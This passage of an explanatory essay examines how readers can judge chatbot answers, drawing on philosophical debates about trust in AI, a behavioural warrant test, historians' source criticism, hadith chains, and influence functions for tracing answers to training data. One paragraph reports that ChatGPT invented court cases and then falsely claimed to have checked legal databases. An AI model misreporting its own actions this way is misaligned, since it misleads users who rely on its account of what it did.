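This doesn't solve the generality problem, because origins also come in many types. The dictionary is a reference book, a book from 1890, and perhaps the work of a careless editor. If we kept dividing the answers for as long as each division changed the accuracy, we could end up with a single answer in every group, and each group's accuracy would be either 100 per cent or zero. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, but people can have good grounds for a false belief. Groups also become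 too small to be good evidence well before they shrink to one answer. If 9 answers out of 10 are true, the long-run accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent.

Someone who only wants to know how confident to be doesn't need the general principle, because they can use only the types they recognise. A reader who knows that the question is medical and concerns an obscure person should be about 60 per cent confident. If they learn that a biographical dictionary contributed, their confidence should rise to about 90 per cent, with allowance for the small sample.

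### How people judge other sources

Most readers have no such table and judge a chatbot the way they judge an unfamiliar website. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that this works badly. He is willing to believe an online shop that lists a product as out of stock, and asks whether he could believe a chatbot even that much. He goes through five strategies people use to decide whether to believe what they find online.

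Readers often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot could never be one, because it produces sentences without regard for whether they are true. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. A chatbot that searches the web can at least show the reader a page, and the reader can then judge the publisher's authority.

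A human author's style is a useful clue to what they know, because people who learn to write like physicists usually pick up some physics. But training gives a model the style whether or not the content is right, so a fluent answer is little evidence that the model knows the subject.

A reader can also consider whether the claim is plausible. Magnus accepts that this works for rejecting answers. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Two of those names don't match the name of the thesis, so a reader can see that the answer is wrong without knowing any philosophy. But he doesn't think plausibility is enough for accepting an answer, because a chatbot's wording, unlike an honest person's, doesn't reliably distinguish a guess from an assertion.

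People also test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. (Magnus calls this "calibration", which here does not mean that confidence matches accuracy.) This usually works, because it would be a coincidence if a source became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. ChatGPT, however, could describe a much-discussed argument about risk in science quite well but described the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis badly. Only a handful of papers use that name. When a model fails just beyond what the reader knows, it may not be a coincidence, since readers tend to be best informed, and models most accurate, on subjects that many people have written about.

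The remaining strategy is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and a reader who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot. How much asking several chatbots helps depends on whether they learned the claim from the same text, which is a question about provenance.

Magnus also doubts that it makes sense to give a chatbot a single accuracy rate. We can't infer Gemini's accuracy from ChatGPT's, and developers change their systems between conversations. Accuracy also varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the user's earlier questions. These points are true, but they make a better case for publishing many rates than for publishing none. A doctor may be excellent on skin conditions and poor on rare infections, and patients benefit from knowing both. Similarly, the large differences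 that Artificial Analysis found help readers choose between models, even though they don't settle whether any particular answer is true.

### Whether chatbots have only words

Several of these objections depend on Magnus's view that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world. He compares a chatbot to a chess program that learned from everything people have written about chess. The program might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer.

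Magnus considers a counterexample, Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on written records of the board game Othello. It learned to suggest mostly legal moves, and the researchers found good evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that Othello-GPT was trained only on games, while a chatbot has also learned from essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*, which could affect its choice of move. Any model of the board that the chatbot has is therefore only a small part of its model of discourse.

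As of 2026, the claim that chatbots only model discourse is too strong. Many chatbots search the web or run programs before answering. Developers also train models on math and programming problems by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, so the training depends on more than resemblance to existing text. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is even harder to explain as imitation, since no published text contained the map.

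But Claude's mistaken reply to John D. Cook about the same conjecture does look like imitation of older text. A model can therefore produce new mathematics in one conversation and repeat outdated text in another. Magnus is still right that the wording of an answer often doesn't show which has happened. His description of chatbot output as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, is also open to dispute. Pritchard (2026) argues in *AI and Bullshit* that chatbot output isn't strictly bullshit, though he finds significant parallels.

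### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard nevertheless thinks people shouldn't trust generative AI as a source of information. In his *Synthese* paper on trust, he accepts that its answers are very likely to be true, but argues that a person who believes an answer only because a model gave it doesn't gain knowledge.

Pritchard distinguishes trust in people from trust in objects. A friend who lies betrays us, but a car that won't start only disappoints us. A trustworthy informant must at least present what they believe to be true. He thinks generative AI can't believe its own sentences because it doesn't understand them, so it is more like a thermometer than a liar. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether it understands.

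For trust in objects, Pritchard requires *safety*, meaning that the outcome we rely on could not easily have failed to occur. Someone dangling from a penthouse balcony is unsafe even if their grip holds. Safety differs from a high success rate. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw, and few people would trust it.

Pritchard also applies safety to beliefs. Someone who thinks about the odds can be almost certain that their lottery ticket has lost, but he says they don't know it, because the balls could easily have fallen differently. They can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, since newspapers take care to print the numbers correctly.

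Models fail this test, he argues, because they sometimes invent facts and sources in surprising ways. When a user points out such an error, the model usually concedes at once, which he takes as a sign that accuracy was never essential to its standard for a good answer. He also notes that an AI system may describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, even though the two look identical to people. The research he cites for this dates from 2019, before modern chatbots. At a conference in February 2026, the philosopher Nikolaj Pedersen also used research on such images to argue that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge. But researchers usually design these images to fool the software, so they are weak evidence that an ordinary question could easily have received a false answer.

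The lottery case also shows that Pritchard's argument is of limited use to someone deciding how confident to be. Before opening the newspaper, a ticket holder in a lottery with odds of 1 in 45 million should already be more than 99.99999 per cent confident of having lost. Even if reading the result turns that justified guess into knowledge, it can hardly raise how confident the ticket holder should be.

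The best objection to Pritchard is that some of a model's answers do seem safe. If a model gives Paris as the capital of France every time, however a user words the question, it could not easily have given a different answer. Its mistakes about obscure surgeons don't change this, just as a witness who is bad at remembering faces is still unlikely to forget her own name. This is the generality problem again, because Pritchard's conclusion depends on treating every answer from generative AI as the product of one method.

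Pritchard could reply that a reader who believes whatever a model says uses the same method for every question. That reader would have believed a false answer to the next question just as readily, and might not have noticed any difference between the two. A reader who trusts models only on easy questions also relies on a sense of which questions are easy. Pritchard explicitly accepts that people can gain knowledge from AI if they combine it with independent support. He and his critics can therefore agree that a careful reader may learn the capital of France from a chatbot.

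Provenance could give a reader some reason to believe a particular answer that the model's overall accuracy doesn't. A parachute that works 99 times in 100 might come close to failing on every jump, or it might be sound but occasionally packed badly. The success rate is the same in both cases, but an engineer who knew how the parachute was made could tell which it was. Similarly, a reader who learns that a program copied a company's founding date from an official register has reason to think the date could not easily have been wrong.

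### Instruments, informants and alternatives

Some philosophers are more optimistic about learning from AI. In the programme of UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco of Georgetown University names four models of how people might gain knowledge from generative AI. It might be an external instrument, like a thermometer, or an artificial agent, like an informant. It might also be part of an extended agent, as a notebook can become part of how its owner remembers, or part of a group agent, such as a research team. Greco suggests that different models may suit different technologies.

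This weakens the case for demanding that every AI system be safe on its own. Suppose a law firm uses a chatbot to find relevant cases, and an assistant opens each one in a legal database before anyone cites it. The chatbot may invent cases, but the firm would not easily cite one. On the group model, the natural question is whether the whole arrangement is safe. Pritchard could answer that the assistant's checking makes it safe and that nobody in the firm simply trusts the chatbot. That seems right, but it means his conclusion applies to fewer real uses of AI than his title suggests.

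*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) proposes a new category instead. Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs based on an instrument's readings, such as those of a fuel gauge, from beliefs based on testimony, which a person gives in sentences. A chatbot fits neither category because it uses sentences but isn't human, so Freiman calls the beliefs people get from it *technology-based*. This lets philosophers examine both the content of an answer and the technical process behind it without treating the chatbot as a person.

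Freiman also rejects the idea that a chatbot's answer is the collective testimony of everyone who wrote its training text. If it were, finding the contributing documents would amount to finding the witnesses. But the people who wrote old web pages never intended to answer this user's question, and treating them as the speakers would draw attention away from the companies and engineers who built the system. The main weakness of Freiman's proposal is that it names a kind of belief without showing whether anyone should hold it. Pritchard could accept the new category and still argue that technology-based beliefs are unsafe.

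Edward Mark, who also spoke at the UC Irvine conference, gives provenance a larger role. He treats a model as a possible reporter of what some authority would say. A reader is justified in believing an answer on this basis if four conditions hold: the reported speaker is an authority on the subject, the speaker has asserted the claim, the model reliably reports what the speaker asserted, and the reader justifiably believes that it does. This account suits questions such as what a drug regulator says about the maximum dose of paracetamol. It is less helpful when thousands of documents contributed to an answer and the model has no single speaker to report.

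### Judging an answer by asking again

A reader may not know how accurate a model is on a particular kind of question or what its sources were. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a test for this situation that uses only the model's behaviour. It applies to recommendations between two options when nobody can look up the right answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Another program varies the question, and the researchers record whether the model's choice changes. The test then grades the recommendation's *warrant*, meaning how widely it holds across these variations.

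| Test | Example | Grade if the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same words, ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword the question | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| Narrow the question | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the question | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

The first test in the table that a recommendation fails determines its grade, and a recommendation that passes every test is graded as having strong warrant. If the choice changes for engineering students, the original recommendation may still be right, but the reader should find out what the student is studying before following it.

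Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 81 recommendations received no warrant, compared with 25 for the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. This partly supports Magnus's concern that irrelevant features of a question affect the answer, though the problem is evidently smaller in better models. Some changes in the answer are reasonable, since a model with no good ground for preferring either option may pick differently each time.

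To test whether the grades were meaningful, the researchers used 40 more questions for which they and outside experts had decided the right grade in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol received exactly that grade on 60 per cent of the questions and GPT-4.1 nano on 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected from random grading. Whenever the experts preferred an option and a model's recommendation earned any warrant, the model had chosen the experts' option.

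The researchers also put each of the original 100 questions to about 20 people. People agreed more on questions where a model's recommendation had received a higher grade, a relationship that was statistically significant for six of the seven models, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. But agreement is an imperfect substitute for truth. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, although measurements could settle that question. The grades also provided information beyond the models' stated confidence, since two models reported 100 per cent confidence in a recommendation they then reversed.

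Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that their test would give strong warrant to everything said by a "stubborn" model that never changed its answers. For factual questions, the greater danger is a model that gives steady answers on most subjects because its training text agrees, even where that text is wrong or out of date. A model with old training data could answer that the Jacobian conjecture was still open every time, however the question was worded, and asking again would not expose the mistake.

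## How do historians separate a document's origin from its accuracy?

Historians have only the documents that survive and what they can learn about the people who made them. They cannot rephrase a question and ask a dead chronicler again. Langlois and Seignobos, two historians at the Sorbonne, explained how to judge documents in a French handbook of 1898, published in English as *Introduction to the Study of History* (1904). They treat a document's origin and accuracy separately because a historian can be right about where a document came from and still be misled by what it says.

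### Establishing where a document came from

*External criticism* establishes who made a document, when and where they made it, what they copied or drew on, and whether the surviving text matches what they wrote. Much of the evidence is in the document itself. Saint Bonaventure was born in 1221, so a poem that survives in eleventh-century handwriting can't be his, even if a scribe put his name on it. A word that nobody used at the supposed date often reveals a forgery. A charter in the name of a Merovingian king, an early ruler of the Franks, must be a forgery if it lacks the set phrases found in genuine Merovingian charters.

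Knowing a document's author and date is not enough if the author copied from someone else, because the reader then needs to know about the original author too. Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, borrowed passages from Suetonius, whose work on Roman emperors was about seven hundred years old. Anyone who used those passages as evidence about the ninth century would be describing the wrong period.

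When external criticism succeeds, historians call the document authentic. Langlois and Seignobos warn that this word, which comes from the law courts, inspires more respect than it should. Calling a document authentic means "that its origin is certain, not that its contents are free from error". The French medievalist Marc Bloch gives an example in *The Historian's Craft*. The tenth-century emperor Otto I signed a grant of territory to the popes that he could not have put into effect. It contradicted what he had done before, and he ignored it afterwards. The grant is undoubtedly genuine, even though common sense suggests a forgery, but a reader who took it as a record of who ruled those lands would be wrong.

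### Questioning each statement

*Internal criticism* concerns what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether the author was in a position to know. Even the meaning can be hard to determine. The Latin word *vel* means "or" in classical texts but "and" in some medieval ones, so a reader with excellent classical Latin could mistake a gift to two people for a gift to one of them.

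Langlois and Seignobos want historians to doubt every statement from the start, instead of waiting until two documents disagree. They noticed that their colleagues tended to divide authors into good and bad and accept everything the good ones had written. Historians were wary of a minor chronicler but repeated whatever they found in Thucydides.

This is a mistake because a document contains many separate statements, and its author may have had good grounds for some and none for others. In a deed of sale, Langlois and Seignobos would separate the date, the place, the seller, the buyer, the property, the price and each condition. The clerk who drew up the deed presumably knew the date, but may have known the price only from what the parties told him.

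The historian then asks whether each statement's author had a reason to mislead. The author may have wanted some practical advantage, or favoured a party, a church or a home town. Vanity is harder to recognise, because people have been vain about different things. Charles IX of France falsely boasted that he had organised the massacre of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572, a claim that a modern reader could easily mistake for a confession. Authors also distort the facts to please their audience or improve a story, so Langlois and Seignobos suggest trusting a scene less the more dramatic it is.

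An honest author can still be mistaken, so historians then ask how well the author could observe what he describes. A junior official who describes a secret council was probably not in the room. A soldier fighting in a battle has little attention to spare for observing it. Reporters have published accounts of meetings they did not attend, based on the printed programme. No single person can observe the number of dead in a battle or the customs of a whole people, so an author who reports such facts must have inferred them from something else. Even a general describing his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him.

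Historians have more reason to believe a statement if it would have been hard to get wrong or pointless to invent. One example is an admission that damages the author's own cause, as when a car dealer volunteers that a car has been in an accident. Others are facts that everyone at the time could check, facts the author mentions only in passing, and very large facts, such as the existence of a city. A sincere tone and plenty of detail don't help much, since a practised liar can supply both.

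Langlois and Seignobos are stricter than most readers need to be. They hold that one statement can never establish a fact, and that a historian who has only Caesar's word should write only "Caesar states that." They admit that historians don't follow this rule in practice, since much of what we know about the institutions of the Gauls and Germans comes only from Caesar and Tacitus. A reader who thinks in probabilities can give Caesar's word some weight without treating the matter as settled.

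Bloch adds that doubting everything is no better than believing everything, and that the two often go together. During the First World War he knew a veterinarian who refused on principle to believe the newspapers but believed any wild story from a chance acquaintance. People who know the method don't always use it. Bloch himself wrote about forgeries, yet his account of the fall of France cites Hermann Rauschning's fake conversations with Hitler three times without questioning them, as the London Review of Books has pointed out.

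### What the kind of document adds

Some of these questions have much the same answer for every document in the same genre. A genre is a kind of document, such as a charter, a novel or a news report, with its own conventions about stating facts. A reader who knows the conventions knows how to interpret a statement and which errors to look for.

In the Middle Ages, newly elected bishops and abbots often began by declaring themselves unworthy and refusing the office. Historians long took these refusals as signs of humility, until they compared enough of them to see that refusing was customary. A proud man and a humble one would both have refused, so the likelihood ratio of a refusal, as evidence of humility, is close to 1. Similarly, clerks copied the pious phrases in a prince's charters from books of model documents, so those phrases are no better evidence of his feelings than the respectful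 words at the end of a modern letter are of its writer's.

Minutes and official reports have a different weakness. The strict rules for drawing them up cause small falsehoods. If the rules require certain people to attend and one of them is late or ill, the clerk is tempted to record that everyone was there. A signature on the minutes therefore shows that a person agreed to them, but not that they attended. The minutes probably still record the main decision correctly.

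Langlois and Seignobos treat memoirs as second-hand documents, even though memoirs look like eyewitness testimony. People often write them decades later, when they have confused one event with another.

Fiction can also be informative if the reader interprets it correctly. When a poet describes golden gates and silver shields, Langlois and Seignobos infer that the poet's world contained gates, shields, gold and silver, but not that anyone had ever made a gate of gold. They also wouldn't conclude that an object in a novel was common, since novelists like exceptional settings.

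Genre doesn't determine whether a statement is true in any of these cases. Some newly elected bishops really were humble, most people named in minutes did attend, and a memoir can be accurate. Genre does affect where a careful reader looks for inaccuracies, and it changes the meaning of some sentences so much that whether they are true is irrelevant.

### A forgery as evidence

A document can be false in both origin and content and still be valuable. The Donation of Constantine, the best-known forgery in European history, is a decree supposedly issued by the fourth-century Roman emperor. Constantine thanks Sylvester, the bishop of Rome, for baptising him and curing his leprosy. He gives Sylvester and his successors the city of Rome, all of Italy and the western provinces, and announces that he will move to Byzantium so that he won't interfere with their rule. Almost everyone accepted the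 decree from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it to support their claims.

The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked the Donation of Constantine in 1440. His arguments are available in English in *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922), which the historian Christopher Coleman translated and introduced. Some concern what would have happened if Constantine had made the gift. Valla could find no record of any governor whom Pope Sylvester appointed, or of anyone who later drove the popes out of their empire. He owned many coins of Constantine and the later emperors, but nobody had ever found a coin from a pope who ruled in their place.

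Valla's other arguments come from the text. It says that Constantine signed the page and laid it over the body of Saint Peter, but he would supposedly have done this after the page was written. Valla recalled that as a boy he was told Job wrote the Book of Job, and he asked how Job could have mentioned his own death. This is one of Valla's weaker points, because a clerk could have written the sentence about Constantine in advance. His best arguments are about vocabulary. In the text, the emperor hands over his *banna*, apparently meaning banners, and Valla could not find such a word in the Latin of Constantine's time.

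Valla had a motive, since he was secretary to Alfonso, the king of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was in conflict with Pope Eugenius IV over territory in Italy. Coleman thinks the treatise may have been part of Alfonso's campaign against the pope. Valla's reasons for writing hardly matter to whether he was right, because he gave arguments that other scholars could check against Roman texts and coins. A reader who knew only his motive might have discounted his conclusion. Nicholas of Cusa, a churchman who did not work for Alfonso, had addressed some of the same points about seven years earlier.

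The same peculiar words then helped scholars work out who had written the Donation. According to Coleman, a form of *banna* is among the usages that point to eighth-century Italy, and several others match the documents of the papal office under Pope Paul I, who reigned from 757 to 767. One passage closely resembles a letter Paul sent in 757. In those years the popes were breaking away from the emperor in Constantinople and taking over his role in Italy, which would explain why the forger dwelt on crowns, robes, palaces and the rank of the Roman clergy. Scholars disagree about some details of this account.

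The Donation is almost worthless as evidence that Constantine gave away half his empire, but it is excellent evidence that someone in the eighth century, probably in Rome, wanted people to believe he had. A document's likelihood ratio always depends on the claim being tested, so discovering the document's true origin can lower the ratio for one claim and raise it for another.

### Judging reports by their transmitters

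Most statements in historical documents are second-hand. Langlois and Seignobos write that a historian should ideally trace such a statement back through each informant to the person who observed the fact. They say the documents hardly ever make this possible, though they mention collections of Arab traditions that list each informant in turn.

Those collections contain hadiths, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. A hadith has two parts, the report itself and an *isnad*, the chain of people who passed it on. The collection that al-Bukhari compiled in the ninth century opens with a hadith that actions are judged by their intentions. Al-Bukhari heard it from al-Humaydi, who heard it from Sufyan, who heard it from Yahya ibn Sa'id. The chain continues through Muhammad ibn Ibrahim and Alqama to Umar, who heard the Prophet say it.

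Muslim scholars developed a thorough system for judging reports by their provenance. They compiled biographies of thousands of transmitters, recording when each one lived, where they travelled and who taught them. They considered a report sound only if each transmitter could have met the next and all of them were honest and accurate. To check accuracy, they compared a transmitter's versions with those of other pupils of the same teacher. A transmitter who often differed from reliable fellow pupils was considered less reliable. The scholars were also wary when a transmitter reported something "from" a teacher without claiming to have heard it, because the transmitter might have left out an unreliable source in between.

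A report passed down a long chain may be inaccurate even when each transmitter is reliable. In this example, there are six transmitters between the Prophet and al-Bukhari. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of passing the report on accurately, the chance that all six did so would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 94 per cent.

The most serious criticism is that people could forge chains as well as reports. Ignaz Goldziher argued in 1890 that many hadiths reflect political and legal disputes that arose after the Prophet's death. Joseph Schacht went further in 1950, noticing that early jurists did not cite certain hadiths in disputes where they would have been decisive, although they later appeared with excellent chains. He concluded that chains tended to grow backwards, as each generation credited its doctrines to an older and greater authority.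 The historian Michael Cook added that a transmitter who had a report from a colleague could name the colleague's teacher instead, which would create an apparently separate chain.

Muhammad Mustafa Azami replied that a jurist's silence about a hadith doesn't prove that it did not exist, and that transmitters in distant cities could hardly have coordinated so many inventions. Harald Motzki studied a large early collection and found that Ibn Jurayj, one of its main transmitters, drew very unevenly on his teachers and sometimes admitted to being unsure. Ibn Jurayj also mostly reported his teacher's own opinions, whereas a forger would have had every reason to name the Prophet. Jonathan Brown answered the charge that hadith scholars looked only at the chain and never at the content by citing cases in which early critics rejected a report because it could not be true.

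Motzki and others also compare the chains with the wording of the reports. If all the people who name a certain teacher share a phrase that nobody else has, they probably did learn the report from that teacher. Such comparisons give good evidence that many chains are genuine for part of their length, but the evidence usually goes back only as far as the person on whom the surviving chains converge. For the hadith about intentions, that person is Yahya ibn Sa'id, who died around 760, well over a century after the Prophet. Many people passed the report on after hearing it from him, but the chain before him has only one name per generation, so a historian has to rely on the character of three or four people.

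### Counting sources

Together, Yahya's pupils make it more certain that Yahya said it, but they add no evidence about whether the Prophet did.

Langlois and Seignobos discuss the same error in copies of manuscripts. Suppose eighteen of twenty copies have one reading of a sentence and two have another. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the other one, the more common reading has a single witness. Scholars identify copies with a common source by their shared mistakes, because scribes working separately from a clean original would not all make the same mistakes in the same places.

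Agreement among sources is stronger evidence when they are independent, meaning that none took the claim from another or from a common origin. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each of three sources is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the sources are independent, these ratios multiply, and the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. If two of them copied the third, they would have repeated its claim whether or not it was true, so their ratios are 1 and the odds are only 3 to 1.

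| Sources that make the same claim | Odds that it is true | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One source and two copies of it | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent sources and a copy of one of them | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three independent sources | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Three sources with an even chance of being independent or copies | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |

The 80 per cent in the last row is much nearer to 75 than to 96 because the agreement is itself a reason to suspect copying. Copies always agree, whereas independent sources often don't. The calculation assumes that a source makes the claim 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. The probability that three independent sources all make the claim is then 0.216 (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) if it is true and 0.008 if it is false. For one source and its copies, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Averaging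 the two cases gives 0.408 for a true claim and 0.104 for a false one, a ratio of 3.9.

This supports a rule that Langlois and Seignobos state without mathematics, that historians should not treat agreement as conclusive until they have shown that the sources are independent. It also explains why they value partial agreement over perfect agreement. Two people who describe the same riot will notice different things and put them in a different order, so if their accounts match in every detail, one of them probably copied the other. If the accounts differ in most respects but both put the first shot at noon, it was probably fired at noon.

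Sources can also lack independence even if none copied another. Three officers of a defeated regiment may write separate accounts but share an interest in blaming the cavalry. Langlois and Seignobos therefore look for witnesses who belonged to different groups and wrote in different conditions, and admit that such witnesses are rare for most periods.

### How historians and fact-checkers read

Sam Wineburg, an educational psychologist, studied whether historians read this way. For *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), he asked eight historians and eight able high-school students to think aloud as they read eight texts about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American War of Independence in 1775. The texts included eyewitness accounts, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a historical novel. The historians looked at who had written a text before reading it 98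 per cent of the time, and the students did so 31 per cent of the time.

Both groups also ranked the texts by how much they would trust them. The historians put the textbook last, below the novel, because the textbook described the colonists standing their ground against British troops, which no eyewitness on either side had reported. One of the best students considered the textbook the most trustworthy because it was "just reporting the facts". A student judging by genre alone would naturally trust a textbook over a novel. The historians used genre to consider what each text was for, and then compared its statements with those in the other texts.

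Knowing more about the period doesn't fully explain the difference. One historian, a medievalist, could answer only a third of Wineburg's factual questions about the Revolution, and two of the students knew more of the answers than one of the historians did. The study was small, though. Interest in an author can also lead a reader astray. Two historians based their whole portrait of a college president as a snob on his use of the word "peasants" in his diary, but Wineburg points out that in 1775 the word could have meant people who worked the land.

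The historians in this study could rely on what Wineburg told them about where each text came from, but on the web, the people behind a site describe it themselves. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and Sarah McGrew gave live websites to 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred that broke away because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants judged an online article against raising the minimum wage. The website was described as the project of a non-partisan research institute, but a public relations firm that worked for restaurants and hotels had created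 it.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the breakaway group (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for judging the main body (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score for judging the wage website, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who found it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

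All the fact-checkers judged the main organisation more reliable, while half the historians would not clearly choose between the two and 60 per cent of the students preferred the breakaway group. The fact-checkers did well because they hardly read the articles at first. They left each site within about half a minute and opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. In the bullying task, eight of the ten historians left the breakaway group's opening page, after an average of 88 seconds compared with 32 for the fact-checkers, but few then looked into the organisation. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the list of references at the end of the bullying article, and several trusted the article more because of it.

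Several earlier projects had successfully taught these habits in person. *Lateral reading* (2021), a later study with the same main title, tested whether an online college course could teach them.

Participants earned points for working out who was behind a site, which is external criticism, and not for judging whether its articles were true. Employers who dislike a higher minimum wage have a motive to claim that it raises prices, but the claim may still be true. A fact-checker who had identified the firm in three minutes would still need to look at research on wages to find out. The study shows that skilled people can establish a website's origin quickly, and that reading the site itself carefully is a poor way to do it.

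### Applying the method to a model's answer

Historians' method of judging a document statement by statement works just as well on a language model's answer. If a model writes a paragraph about a nineteenth-century surgeon, the reader can separately check the year of birth, the hospital, the operation that made the surgeon famous and the name of a pupil. The model may have seen the hospital in hundreds of documents and the pupil in none, so a reader who checks the hospital and then trusts the rest is making the same mistake historians once made with Thucydides.

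Suspicion of copies matters even more with language models than in an archive. The web is full of reprints, and developers add machine-written paraphrases to training data, so a hundred pages that support a claim may go back to one press release. The method of shared mistakes could help a reader judge whether several chatbots learned from the same text. If two models give the same wrong middle name for the surgeon, they probably share a source, and a reader should be slower to treat their agreement on other details as independent confirmation.

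Other parts of the method can't be applied to a model's output. Langlois and Seignobos ask where the author stood, what the author could see and how soon the author wrote it down. A model answering from memory did not witness the event, and its sentence may not come from any one person's observation. A medieval chronicle written by several people often changes in style or opinion where one writer's work meets another's, and scholars can use those changes to separate the parts. When the style is uniform throughout, Langlois and Seignobos advise admitting that the joins are hard to see. Models write in a uniform style whether they are repeating an encyclopedia, confusing two people with similar names or filling a gap with something plausible.

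The questions about motive apply only loosely to a model, which need not want anything from the reader. But developers train models on people's preferences between answers, which could have an effect much like an author's wish to please the public. The historian's questions fit best when a chatbot has searched and taken a statement from a page the reader can open, because the reader can then look up who wrote the page and consider whether that person was in a position to know.

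## Can an answer be traced to the documents that produced it?

When a model answers from memory, the reader has no source to check. Someone would first have to find the documents that contributed to the answer among millions or billions of others. The direct way to test whether a document contributed is to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changes.

### The retraining test

Training a large model even once is expensive, and this test requires training a new model for each document. Applying it to a model trained on 365 million web passages, a modest number by current standards, would take 365 million more training runs.

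Even one training run per document would not reliably measure each document's effect. Training depends partly on chance, such as the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same text differ slightly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that such differences strongly affect the measured effect of removing one document. The test can also miss the combined effect of many documents, such as the thousands of pages that give the moon's diameter. Researchers therefore run it only on small models or a few answers, and otherwise estimate what it would show.

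### Influence functions

Most estimates use influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. For example, suppose a model with a single weight summarises ten numbers by their average, which is 10, and one of the numbers is 19. Retraining without the 19 gives 81/9, or 9. To estimate this without retraining, we work out how fast the average falls as the 19 begins to count for less, and assume it keeps falling at that rate until the 19 counts for nothing. This gives 9.1. With a million numbers instead of ten, the error would be negligible.

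Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the version for language models. Leaving out a scaling factor, and choosing the sign so that a positive score means the document made the answer more probable, it is:

influence of document d on answer a = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

| Term | In words |
|---|---|
| ∇L(a) | The gradient of the answer's loss: a list showing, for each weight, how steeply the loss on the answer rises as that weight increases |
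| ∇L(d) | The same list for the loss on the document |
| H | The Hessian: a table showing how quickly the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights change, which is the curvature of the loss |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of that table, which converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move |
| ᵀ | A sign that the two lists are to be multiplied entry by entry and the results added up |

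Training on a document changes the model's weights to make that document more probable. If the same changes also make the answer more probable, the document gets a high score. The Hessian accounts for some weights moving more freely than others. For example, in a model with two weights that don't interact, an answer gradient of (2, 1) and a document gradient of (3, −1) have a dot product of 6 − 1 = 5, which suggests that the document helped. But if the curvature is 6 for the first weight and 1 for the second, dividing each term by its curvature gives a corrected score of 6/6 − 1/1 = 0. The document's help through the first weight is cancelled by its harm through the second, because the second moves more easily.

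For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, so nobody can invert it directly. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent, and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Calculating the gradients also takes a lot of computation. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all the training documents for a single question would take about as much as pretraining, so they searched only a sample.

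A more serious problem than the amount of computation is that the derivation assumes training has reached the lowest point of the loss. In practice, developers stop training earlier, and many different settings of the weights would do about equally well. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match the retraining test poorly in neural networks. The functions instead approximate a more local change, in which the model fits one document slightly better while its weights and its other predictions stay close to what they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise interprets influence as the response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining would do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data. A high score therefore identifies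 a document as a possible contributor, which other evidence has to confirm.

### Supporting the answer and moving the model

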